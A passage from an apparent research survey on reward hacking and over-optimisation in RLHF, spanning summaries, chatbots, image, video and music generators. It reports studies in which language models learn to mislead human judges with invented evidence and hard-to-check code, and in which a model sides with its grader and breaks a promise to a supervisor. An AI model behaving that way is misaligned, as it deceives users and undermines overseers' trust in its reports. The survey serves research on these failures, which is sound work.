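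The effect of labelling errors also depends on the set-up. In one test by Tien and colleagues, a simulated judge mislabelled just under 3% of pairs, and adding more of its comparisons appeared to make the policy worse. Higher error rates did less damage to the Atari agents, possibly because those agents received new labels throughout training, whereas Tien and colleagues fixed their reward model before training the policy.

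Recent robotics projects often remove people from the comparisons. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose vision-language model, to compare videos of robots. They used preferences partly because a reward chosen only for task completion could lead a robot to hit a nail with the handle of the hammer. In their simulations, they made the robot arm transparent in the images used to train the reward model, so that the arm could not hide the objects from view the way the hand did in 2017.

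Automatic labels and human judgement can still differ on a real robot. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models gave high scores to robot behaviour that was unsafe or only looked like the task, and that human evaluators rejected.

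## Experiments with text

The argument that these difficulties are specific to language relies mostly on experiments with summaries, question answering and chat. The failures in these experiments are real, but most of the experiments involved an unreliable judge as well as text, so either could be the cause.

### Summaries that copied their source

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on two kinds of task. The first was to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, even though the reward model had learned from only 5,000 human judgements, all collected before GPT-2's training began. Collecting judgements during training made no clear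 difference. So RLHF can work well on text even when the reward model isn't updated during training.

The other task was to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with up to 60,000 judgements. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts, but they liked them less than those from a program that copied the first three sentences.

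Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries and found 29 and 26 accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

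The labellers preferred what the reward model rewarded, so the model was not the main problem, and new judgements could not correct the copying as they had corrected bad play on Atari. The shortcut depends on text, but its cause is more general. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors also rewarded something easy to see, hitting the ball, more than scoring points.

### Summaries that got worse with training

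For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers changed how they worked with labellers. They sent out comparisons in large batches, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and regularly checked the labellers' choices against their own. Labellers then preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The researchers also checked that their model wasn't just copying. Better labelling probably helped, but they had also switched to larger models and concentrated on Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences works badly.

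They then tested how hard they could train against an early version of their reward model. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Training past the point where a higher score means a better output is called reward over-optimisation.

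Over-optimisation can occur without human judges. The researchers saw it with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They also cite a robotics project that found similar behaviour in learned rewards, so the problem isn't specific to text.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracking this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the proxies and recorded the gold score as the true reward.

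They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-$n$ doesn't change the model, but it changes which answers come out, so it also has a KL divergence from the starting model, equal to $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

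$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting model's average gold score is 0, and one unit is a standard deviation. Each method has its own $\alpha$, which determines the early gains, and $\beta$, which determines how quickly they disappear. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000 well.

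Setting the slope of the best-of-$n$ curve to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
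| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With best-of-$n$, ten samples give most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the peak gain is 1.34, at a KL divergence of about 20. Beyond a divergence of about 148, the policy is worse than the starting model. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ in the experiments, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

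With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

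Random error that follows a bell curve and is unrelated to quality cannot explain the decline, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' result on light-tailed errors. Such error only makes the gains in quality smaller than the gains in score, by half if error and quality vary equally. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

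They also calculated, but did not test, the benefit of collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model during training. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, splitting training into $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score. In the reinforcement-learning example, four rounds would more than double the gain at the peak. This agrees with the Atari experiments, where serious reward hacking persisted only when the feedback stopped.

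### What a gold model can stand for

Labels from a gold model have the same strengths and limits as other synthetic labels. They are perfectly consistent, so any gap between gold and proxy scores must come from the proxy, but they can't be used to study disagreement between judges or flaws that most people miss.

The gold model also can't stand for what people actually want. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Those two gold scores seem reasonable, but the proxy's top answer out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

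The gold model was trained on human judgements and has its own errors, some of which optimisation may exploit without lowering the gold score. Proxies built on the same family of language models may share those errors. Quality as judged by human readers could therefore peak earlier than the curves suggest.

Gao and colleagues used only text, but their formulas contain nothing specific to it, and their experiments had no human judge to persuade. The frozen reward models on Atari produced the same kind of rise and fall. Over-optimisation is therefore one of the weaker arguments for treating language as a special case, although the exact curves could differ in other fields.

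Later work with text found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule based on a selection problem. In the simplest version of its model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of $N$ draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers. The gain from $M$ comparisons therefore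 cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

The experiments tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when random noise changed a third of them. With the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm of $M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slowly diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The experiments did not test the rule with human preferences.

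The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. The theory's ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so optimising that proxy cannot make answers worse on average. For the true score to fall, the reward model must be overconfident about some answers it has little data on, which can happen with any kind of output.

### Longer answers

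Length is the best-studied surface feature in RLHF for language. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length and compared rewards within each group before and after training. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length.

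| Preference data | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with learned reward | Wins with length reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web questions, judged by people | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, ranked by upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, labelled automatically | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The wins are against the starting model. A group of OpenAI models chose the winners in place of people, and these models may be biased towards long answers. But length alone didn't determine their choices. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though for the web questions and conversations these answers were longer than those from length training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so that the model's answers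 got longer by adding detail.

The preference data was only mildly biased towards length. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56% of the labels for web questions, 60% for technical questions and 63% for conversations. The reward models were much more strongly biased, with correlations between score and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Most comparisons were hard for them to learn from, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length.

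Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. For technical questions, this removed the correlation and produced a model whose answers were shorter than the starting model's and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. For web questions, the resulting reward model was right only 53% of the time, so it had apparently learned little except length. For conversations, the correlation barely changed.

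Larger reward models also seem to help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

Length bias doesn't depend on human judges, since it also appears in the conversation data, where a program created the labels by prompting a language model for better and worse replies. This kind of bias requires only an easily learned feature that appears slightly more often in good outputs than in bad ones. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, fast joint movements were such a feature. Text adds the freedom to vary in length. The clips that Christiano's contractors compared all lasted a second or two, so a reward model had little chance to learn that longer was better.

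Removing the length bias does not remove over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and quality, but quality still declined, and the decline may have got worse.

### Reward models that pass their tests

Developers usually choose reward models by how accurately the models rank answers on a benchmark. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports best averages of about 93% on RewardBench, a widely used language benchmark. RewardBench 2 is harder because a reward model must pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes.

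A reward model that scores well on benchmarks may still train a chatbot badly. *R-Align* (2026) trained one chatbot with each of two language-model judges, which scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The chatbot trained with the lower-scoring judge kept improving, while the other got worse. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a milder version of this problem, in which RewardBench scores were a useful guide overall but a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more.

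*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models' benchmark rankings with the results of using the models. The rank correlations with reinforcement-learning results were 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks and 0.37 for a new one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures appear to come from ranking only six reward models, so chance could easily explain the differences.

The predictions were poor partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that some mistakes are harmless in training and a few even help. Measures that weight mistakes by the harm they do usually predicted results better, but sometimes still poorly. The same problem occurred in robotics, where Robometer's good overall accuracy hid its trouble with the wrong drawer, the one mistake that mattered in training.

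### Answers that convince people they are right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) directly tested whether RLHF makes text more misleading to people, which a gold model cannot show. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

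For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot had mostly tested programs with a few simple inputs. This crude reward correlated with a human judge's ratings almost as strongly (0.59) as two judges' ratings correlated with each other (0.63).

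The final judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | All judgements that were wrong |
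| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. Most individual judges became less accurate, though they spent about as much time as before, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

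The reading model made up evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented quotations and statistics fitted the argument, and the model stopped contradicting itself halfway through. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated structure, and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Many wrong programs passed every test that the judges wrote. One of them passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the easily rejected program from before RLHF passed 58%.

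As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. So reinforcement learning makes text misleading only when the rewards share some of the judges' weaknesses.

The time limits also meant that the readers could check only parts of the passage, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. They were judging something they could not fully see, which is the situation Lang and colleagues describe. With unlimited time, they might have accepted fewer wrong answers, though many chatbot users also spend no more than three minutes checking an answer.

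### Text that argues for itself

Unlike the robotic hand, the model in the reading experiment gave reasons to believe its answer, and some of those reasons were false. An argument can mislead a judge who would otherwise just have been unsure. It can also contain confident wording, a reply to a likely objection or a direct appeal to the judge. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or flattering. Flattery has also caused problems in a released chatbot.

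Misleading arguments are also easier to reuse than physical tricks. A robot that stands between the camera and an object benefits only with that camera and that kind of task. A confident tone or an invented statistic can support almost any answer, so a policy that learns to use them on one question can do the same on thousands of others. This is a good reason to expect some failures to be worse in language, particularly when the judge cannot easily check the facts.

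The programming experiment shows that people can also be misled without persuasion. The programs contained no arguments for their own correctness, but they passed weak tests and were hard to inspect, and the share of wrong programs that judges approved rose by 18 percentage points. The rise was about 24 points in the reading task, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to argument. A better test would show people the same wrong answers with and without the arguments.

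The ability to argue also isn't limited to language tasks. A household robot that writes a report on its cleaning could learn to describe a dirty kitchen as clean, and a judge who reads the report instead of visiting the kitchen might believe it. By contrast, a chatbot that can only answer A or B has much less room to persuade anyone.

### Models that side with their grader

Wen and colleagues' models could learn misleading habits without knowing that anyone was judging them. More capable models may know a lot about how developers grade their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training makes models act on such knowledge. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

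It is hard to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In the first copy's set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the second copy's set, the preferences were reversed. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

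The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the user-pleasing model put users ahead of the grader. They think they had trained that model less successfully than the others.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

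In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. After training on documents with these preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before training on either set of documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did after the first set, so the training mainly made it more honest when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty.

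The grader in these documents was a program that checked code, not a person or a reward model fitted to human preferences, so the result is indirect evidence about RLHF. But even a perfect judge might not prevent reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is a case of the general problem that Casper and colleagues describe, in which a model learns a wrong goal that coincides with the right one during training.

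An Atari agent can exploit a faulty reward without any concept of a grader. Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues use the term, requires a model that knows what a grader is and can guess what the grader rewards. Language models can learn this from their training text, including text about how developers train AI systems. A robot controlled by such a model could use this knowledge in a task that involves no writing.

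## Experiments with images, video and music

Image, video and music generators resemble chatbots more closely than game-playing agents or simulated robots do. Their training starts from a pretrained model that is worth staying close to, and one score usually covers a whole picture or clip. If the failures found with text come from this training setup rather than from language itself, similar failures should appear in these generators.

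### Photographs that turned into drawings

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration of how to train one on a reward. They treated each step as an action and gave the reward only after the last one. Nothing outside the model intervenes between steps, so a picture develops much as a language model's reply does, word by word. The exact probability of a finished picture, unlike that of a language model's reply, is infeasible to compute, but their method needed only the probability of each step, which they could compute.

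In one experiment, Stable Diffusion was trained on prompts that named common animals, and the reward was a predictor of aesthetic quality fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The model produced realistic pictures before this training and artistic drawings afterwards. The highest-rated images in the predictor's data were mostly artworks, so the predictor had probably learned to reward looking like art.

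For another reward, a vision-language model described each picture, and a program measured how well the description matched the prompt. Training made the pictures match their prompts much better. Before training, the image model had never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike". But nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, though nobody had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model had mostly seen such scenes as illustrations, or that the vision-language model recognised simple cartoons more easily. The reward would be at fault only in the second case.

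Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimisation, and they had no true reward for judging whether the drawings were worse than the photographs. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a bug in Black and colleagues' original aesthetic reward, so its published scores are unreliable.

*Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that this kind of fine-tuning can make a model's pictures too similar to one another. We should expect some loss of variety in any medium when the KL penalty is weak, even if the reward is perfect.

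### Saturated colours and extra limbs

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for reward hacking directly. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text. They used four rewards:

- HPS, the reward model that Wu and colleagues fitted to people's choices between images
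- an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- HPS and the detector together
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

Each reward mainly improved the qualities it measured. Training on HPS produced over-saturated colours and pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or the vision-language model produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, but these scored lower for aesthetics and human preference. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the colours were still over-saturated.

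All four rewards led to distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such a fault. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. The best of the eight existing reward models they tested was right 68% of the time, counting ties as half. These results explain why training did so little to discourage distortions, but they don't measure how well the models predict preferences, because people may prefer the distorted picture overall.

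Reward hacking did not always make the pictures worse overall. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate pictures generated from a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. Training the smaller version of Janus-Pro (1 billion parameters) on HPS raised its realism score from 0.36 to 0.45, despite the saturated colours. Training the larger version (7 billion) on HPS lowered its realism score from 0.55 to 0.47 but raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65. A weaker generator may have more room for real improvement, as Gao and colleagues' smaller language model did.

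The distortions were fairly easy for a machine to detect. Hong and colleagues tuned the wording of a question on about 200 examples, then used it to ask a general vision-language model whether each picture contained unrealistic faults. The model was right on 80% of the pairs. Adding its score to HPS during training raised realism to 0.58 for the smaller generator and 0.66 for the larger one, but lowered the aesthetic score somewhat.

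### Five million votes

HPS is a fairly old reward model, so a better one might have avoided these problems. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with far more data in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work at Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena and also collects votes on pictures. They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators, then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a strong open image generator.

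When the generator was trained on this reward alone, an AI judge preferred its pictures to the original's at best 50.7% of the time, and they got worse with further training. They remained at least as attractive as the original's but left out more and more of what the prompt requested. When Ideogram 4, another strong generator, was trained on votes alone, its pictures won only 26.6% of comparisons.

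Ban and colleagues then added rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no questions about a picture. A language model wrote an average of 18 questions from each prompt, such as whether a logo was round. During training, a vision-language model answered them, and the reward was the share of yes answers. The table shows how often FLUX.2-dev beat its original version after training with different rewards.

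| Rewards used in training | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Votes, checklist and limits on additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The checklist was easy to exploit too. Trained on the checklist alone, the generator lost detail and ignored requested styles. Even when trained on both votes and the checklist, it sometimes added objects to make the requested ones easier to recognise. When prompted for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

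Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about unwanted additions, but used them only for prompts that called for strict obedience. When they applied these questions to every prompt, the win rate was 60.5%, compared with 64.2%, because the generator also removed harmless background detail from pictures where the user had left it free to invent.

Two faults recurred among 205 remaining failures. The generator added garbled lettering, and it turned illustrations into photographs even when the prompt named an illustrator's style. Black and colleagues' generator had drifted the other way, from photographs to drawings. The direction of the drift evidently depends on the reward and the generator.

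The vetoes target these two faults. If $z$ is the preference score in standard deviations above the average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a relevant fault and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

A faulty picture that scores 1.2 therefore gets 0, while a faulty picture that scores −0.5 keeps that score. A picture without the fault gets no extra reward for passing the detector. Such a reward would give the generator another score to exploit, because the detector is also imperfect. When Ban and colleagues added one, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

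The vetoes alone did not raise the win rate, but the models trained with and without them failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave the best result. In blind voting by Arena's users, the averaged model scored 69 Elo points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The model trained without vetoes scored 57 points above the original. The 12-point difference is within the margin of error, so the live results are strong evidence for the rubrics but not for the vetoes.

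The votes-only models were never tested in live voting. The evidence against them comes from AI judges whose instructions list faithfulness to the prompt as a criterion, and voters might have penalised departures from the prompt less. The two judges also disagreed about which preference reward was worse. GPT-5.4 gave the generator trained on votes a win rate of 41.7%, and gave one trained on PickScore, an older reward model by Kirstain and colleagues, 51.7%. Gemini ranked them in the opposite order.

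### Why more votes did not solve the problem

More votes did raise the win rate. With the checklist and the limits on additions in place, it was 53.7% when the reward model had learned from 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. But even 10,000 votes with the other rewards gave a slightly better result than 5 million votes without them.

Ban and colleagues blame the practice of combining everything people like about a picture into one score. Suppose better lighting adds 0.5 to the score and leaving out a requested object subtracts 0.2. If lighting is easier to improve, a generator can raise its score while omitting objects. Collecting more votes would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't prevent this. People also vote on ordinary pictures, which rarely have serious omissions, so the votes reveal little about how much people would mind a picture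 that left out half of what they requested.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, point out that the comparisons add to the problem because the two pictures in a pair usually differ in style, flaws and content at once. A reward model can therefore predict most votes from appearance without checking the content. Votes on chatbot replies also reflect a mix of reasons.

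Su and colleagues' evidence comes from HPSv3, a reward model that Ma and colleagues made by fine-tuning a vision-language model on more than a million preference pairs. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 57% to 67%. But its accuracy on Winoground, which tests matching pictures to captions that use the same words in different arrangements, fell from 83% to 67%. Training on preferences damaged an ability that the reward model needed to check whether a picture followed its prompt. On a similar model, Su and colleagues tried gentler fine-tuning and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, but neither preserved the ability well enough.

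They had more success with a different kind of pair, made up of one picture and two prompts, only one of them correct. Because the picture is the same for both prompts, a reward model cannot use its appearance to choose between them. A reward model trained on a mixture of these and ordinary pairs improved at both tasks. Generators trained with it also handled prompts with several objects better than those trained with HPSv3, although HPSv3 was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

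Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They sampled 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that some prompts allow much higher scores than others. If training pushes every picture towards the same high target, a generator that already does well on a prompt with a low ceiling can get closer to the target only by exploiting the reward. The argument also applies to text, since a chatbot under pressure to score as highly on a simple factual question as on an essay might pad its answer.

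Ba and colleagues also suspect that reward models are easier to exploit when they predict human choices poorly. When they trained with CLIP, a general measure of how well a picture matches a text, as the only reward, the CLIP score rose by 7% while the scores from two models of human preference fell by 3% and 4%. CLIP predicted human choices only 60% of the time, compared with 73% and 88% for the two preference models. But CLIP wasn't trained to predict human preferences, so the preference scores may have fallen as much because of what CLIP measures as because of its low accuracy.

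### Videos that stopped moving

Unlike single pictures, videos contain motion, which rewards for video often handle badly. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied edits that should change one thing and preserve the rest, such as changing a person's clothes while the person keeps walking. They made three worse versions of each edited clip. One repeated every second frame, another repeated every fourth frame, and the last was completely frozen.

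One reward combined how well a video followed the instruction, how similar it was to the source, and how consistent its frames were. In 97% of cases, it gave its highest score to one of the worse versions. Without the consistency term, which is highest when nothing moves, this fell to 62%.

Two learned reward models for video, VideoScore and VideoReward, chose a worse version in 80% and 76% of cases, respectively. Three of the four candidates were worse versions, so random choice would give 75%. Overall, the models seem to have been nearly insensitive to the loss of motion, but the part of VideoReward meant to judge motion quality was clearly biased in favour of it, choosing a worse version 98% of the time.

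The 25 human raters had no such trouble. In 500 votes, they preferred the original to the version that repeated every second frame 96% of the time, and to the one that repeated every fourth frame 98% of the time. The fault was in the reward models, not in human judgement. An ordinary test of correlation with human ratings of real edits would have missed the problem, because the combined reward scored 0.55, almost the same as the 0.57 for a new reward model that Li and colleagues built to detect motion.

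Training one video generator against the combined reward reduced motion by 61%, although its clips matched their instructions better. In a second generator, tested on only eight source videos, motion rose by 19% with the same reward but fell by 42% with VideoScore. So the effect depends on the generator as well as the reward. Selecting the best of several ordinary clips caused no comparable loss of motion, probably because the generator rarely produces a nearly still clip by chance. Motion stayed close to its original level in both generators with Li and colleagues' new reward, which takes the differences between frames as a separate input.

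Other projects report the same tendency. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) attributes it to rewards that favour sharp, stable pictures, and adds that a single judgement of a whole video tends to miss brief faults. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) found that applying an image reward to randomly chosen frames reduced a measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points. An image reward cannot detect movement, so it does not penalise a generator for producing less of it. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) proposes a partial remedy that combines several rewards and gives less weight to any that no longer provide useful guidance.

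### Music that ignored its description

The main evidence for music is *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024). Google offered its music generator, MusicLM, to the public. Each user typed a description, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the better one. Google gave no instructions about what to listen for. This produced 300,000 comparisons from people who had listened to both clips.

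The reward model fitted to these comparisons predicted users' choices only 60% of the time. The researchers also agreed with the users on only 60% of 156 pairs. Cideron and colleagues contrast this with agreement of 73–77% for summaries and conclude that musical taste is especially subjective. But the gap may overstate the difference between music and text, because the labellers and researchers who compared summaries followed shared instructions, while the music researchers were guessing strangers' choices.

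Even this weak reward model was useful, because a reward model can misjudge many individual pairs and still give good guidance on average. Experienced listeners preferred the trained generator's music to the original's 74% of the time, not counting ties. Training first on automatic measures of sound quality and match to the description, and then on users' choices, raised the figure to 87%.

Training for too long caused familiar problems. Over-optimisation on the users' choices began after fewer than 2,000 steps, and the music then matched its description much less closely. Over-training on sound quality eventually lowered the score from the user-preference model. In both cases, the decline was measured with a different automatic score, so the experiment doesn't show how much listeners would have minded.

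The users' choices explain why the music drifted away from the descriptions. Users preferred the clip that better matched the description only 51.6% of the time, and removing the description from the reward model's input barely affected its accuracy. Following the description therefore did little to raise the generator's reward. Ban and colleagues' picture generator had a similar problem with omitted objects. In both cases, people judged outputs that differed in many ways, and their choices were weak evidence of how well an output followed the prompt.

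Few others have been able to test these results. The 2025 review *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* describes the MusicRL data as private and as the largest known collection of preferences for generated music.

### Whether images are harder because nobody can check them

Hong and colleagues write that text offers signals that a program or a reader can verify, such as correctness and factuality, while rewards for images are often imperfect substitutes for human preference. This implies that images are harder than language, the reverse of the usual argument.

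Mathematical answers can be checked against an answer key, unlike the attractiveness of a picture, but advice and poetry have no answer key either. Some properties of pictures are also easy to check. Ban and colleagues rewarded Ideogram 4 for spelling requested words correctly, and Black and colleagues used file size, which can be measured exactly, as a reward. Whether an output can be checked depends more on what the user asked for than on the medium.

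*Wan-R1* (2026) similarly concludes, from an experiment with mazes, that learned rewards are more vulnerable with video than with text, because text is made of discrete symbols and is easier to verify. When a vision-language model judged whether a generated video solved the maze, the generator learned to show a figure moving confidently along a plausible but wrong path. But a maze has a definite solution, and a reward that measured progress along the correct path trained the generator stably, so the problem came from using an unreliable judge for a checkable task. The checkable reward also needed a safeguard, since the generator could otherwise cheat by removing walls from the maze.

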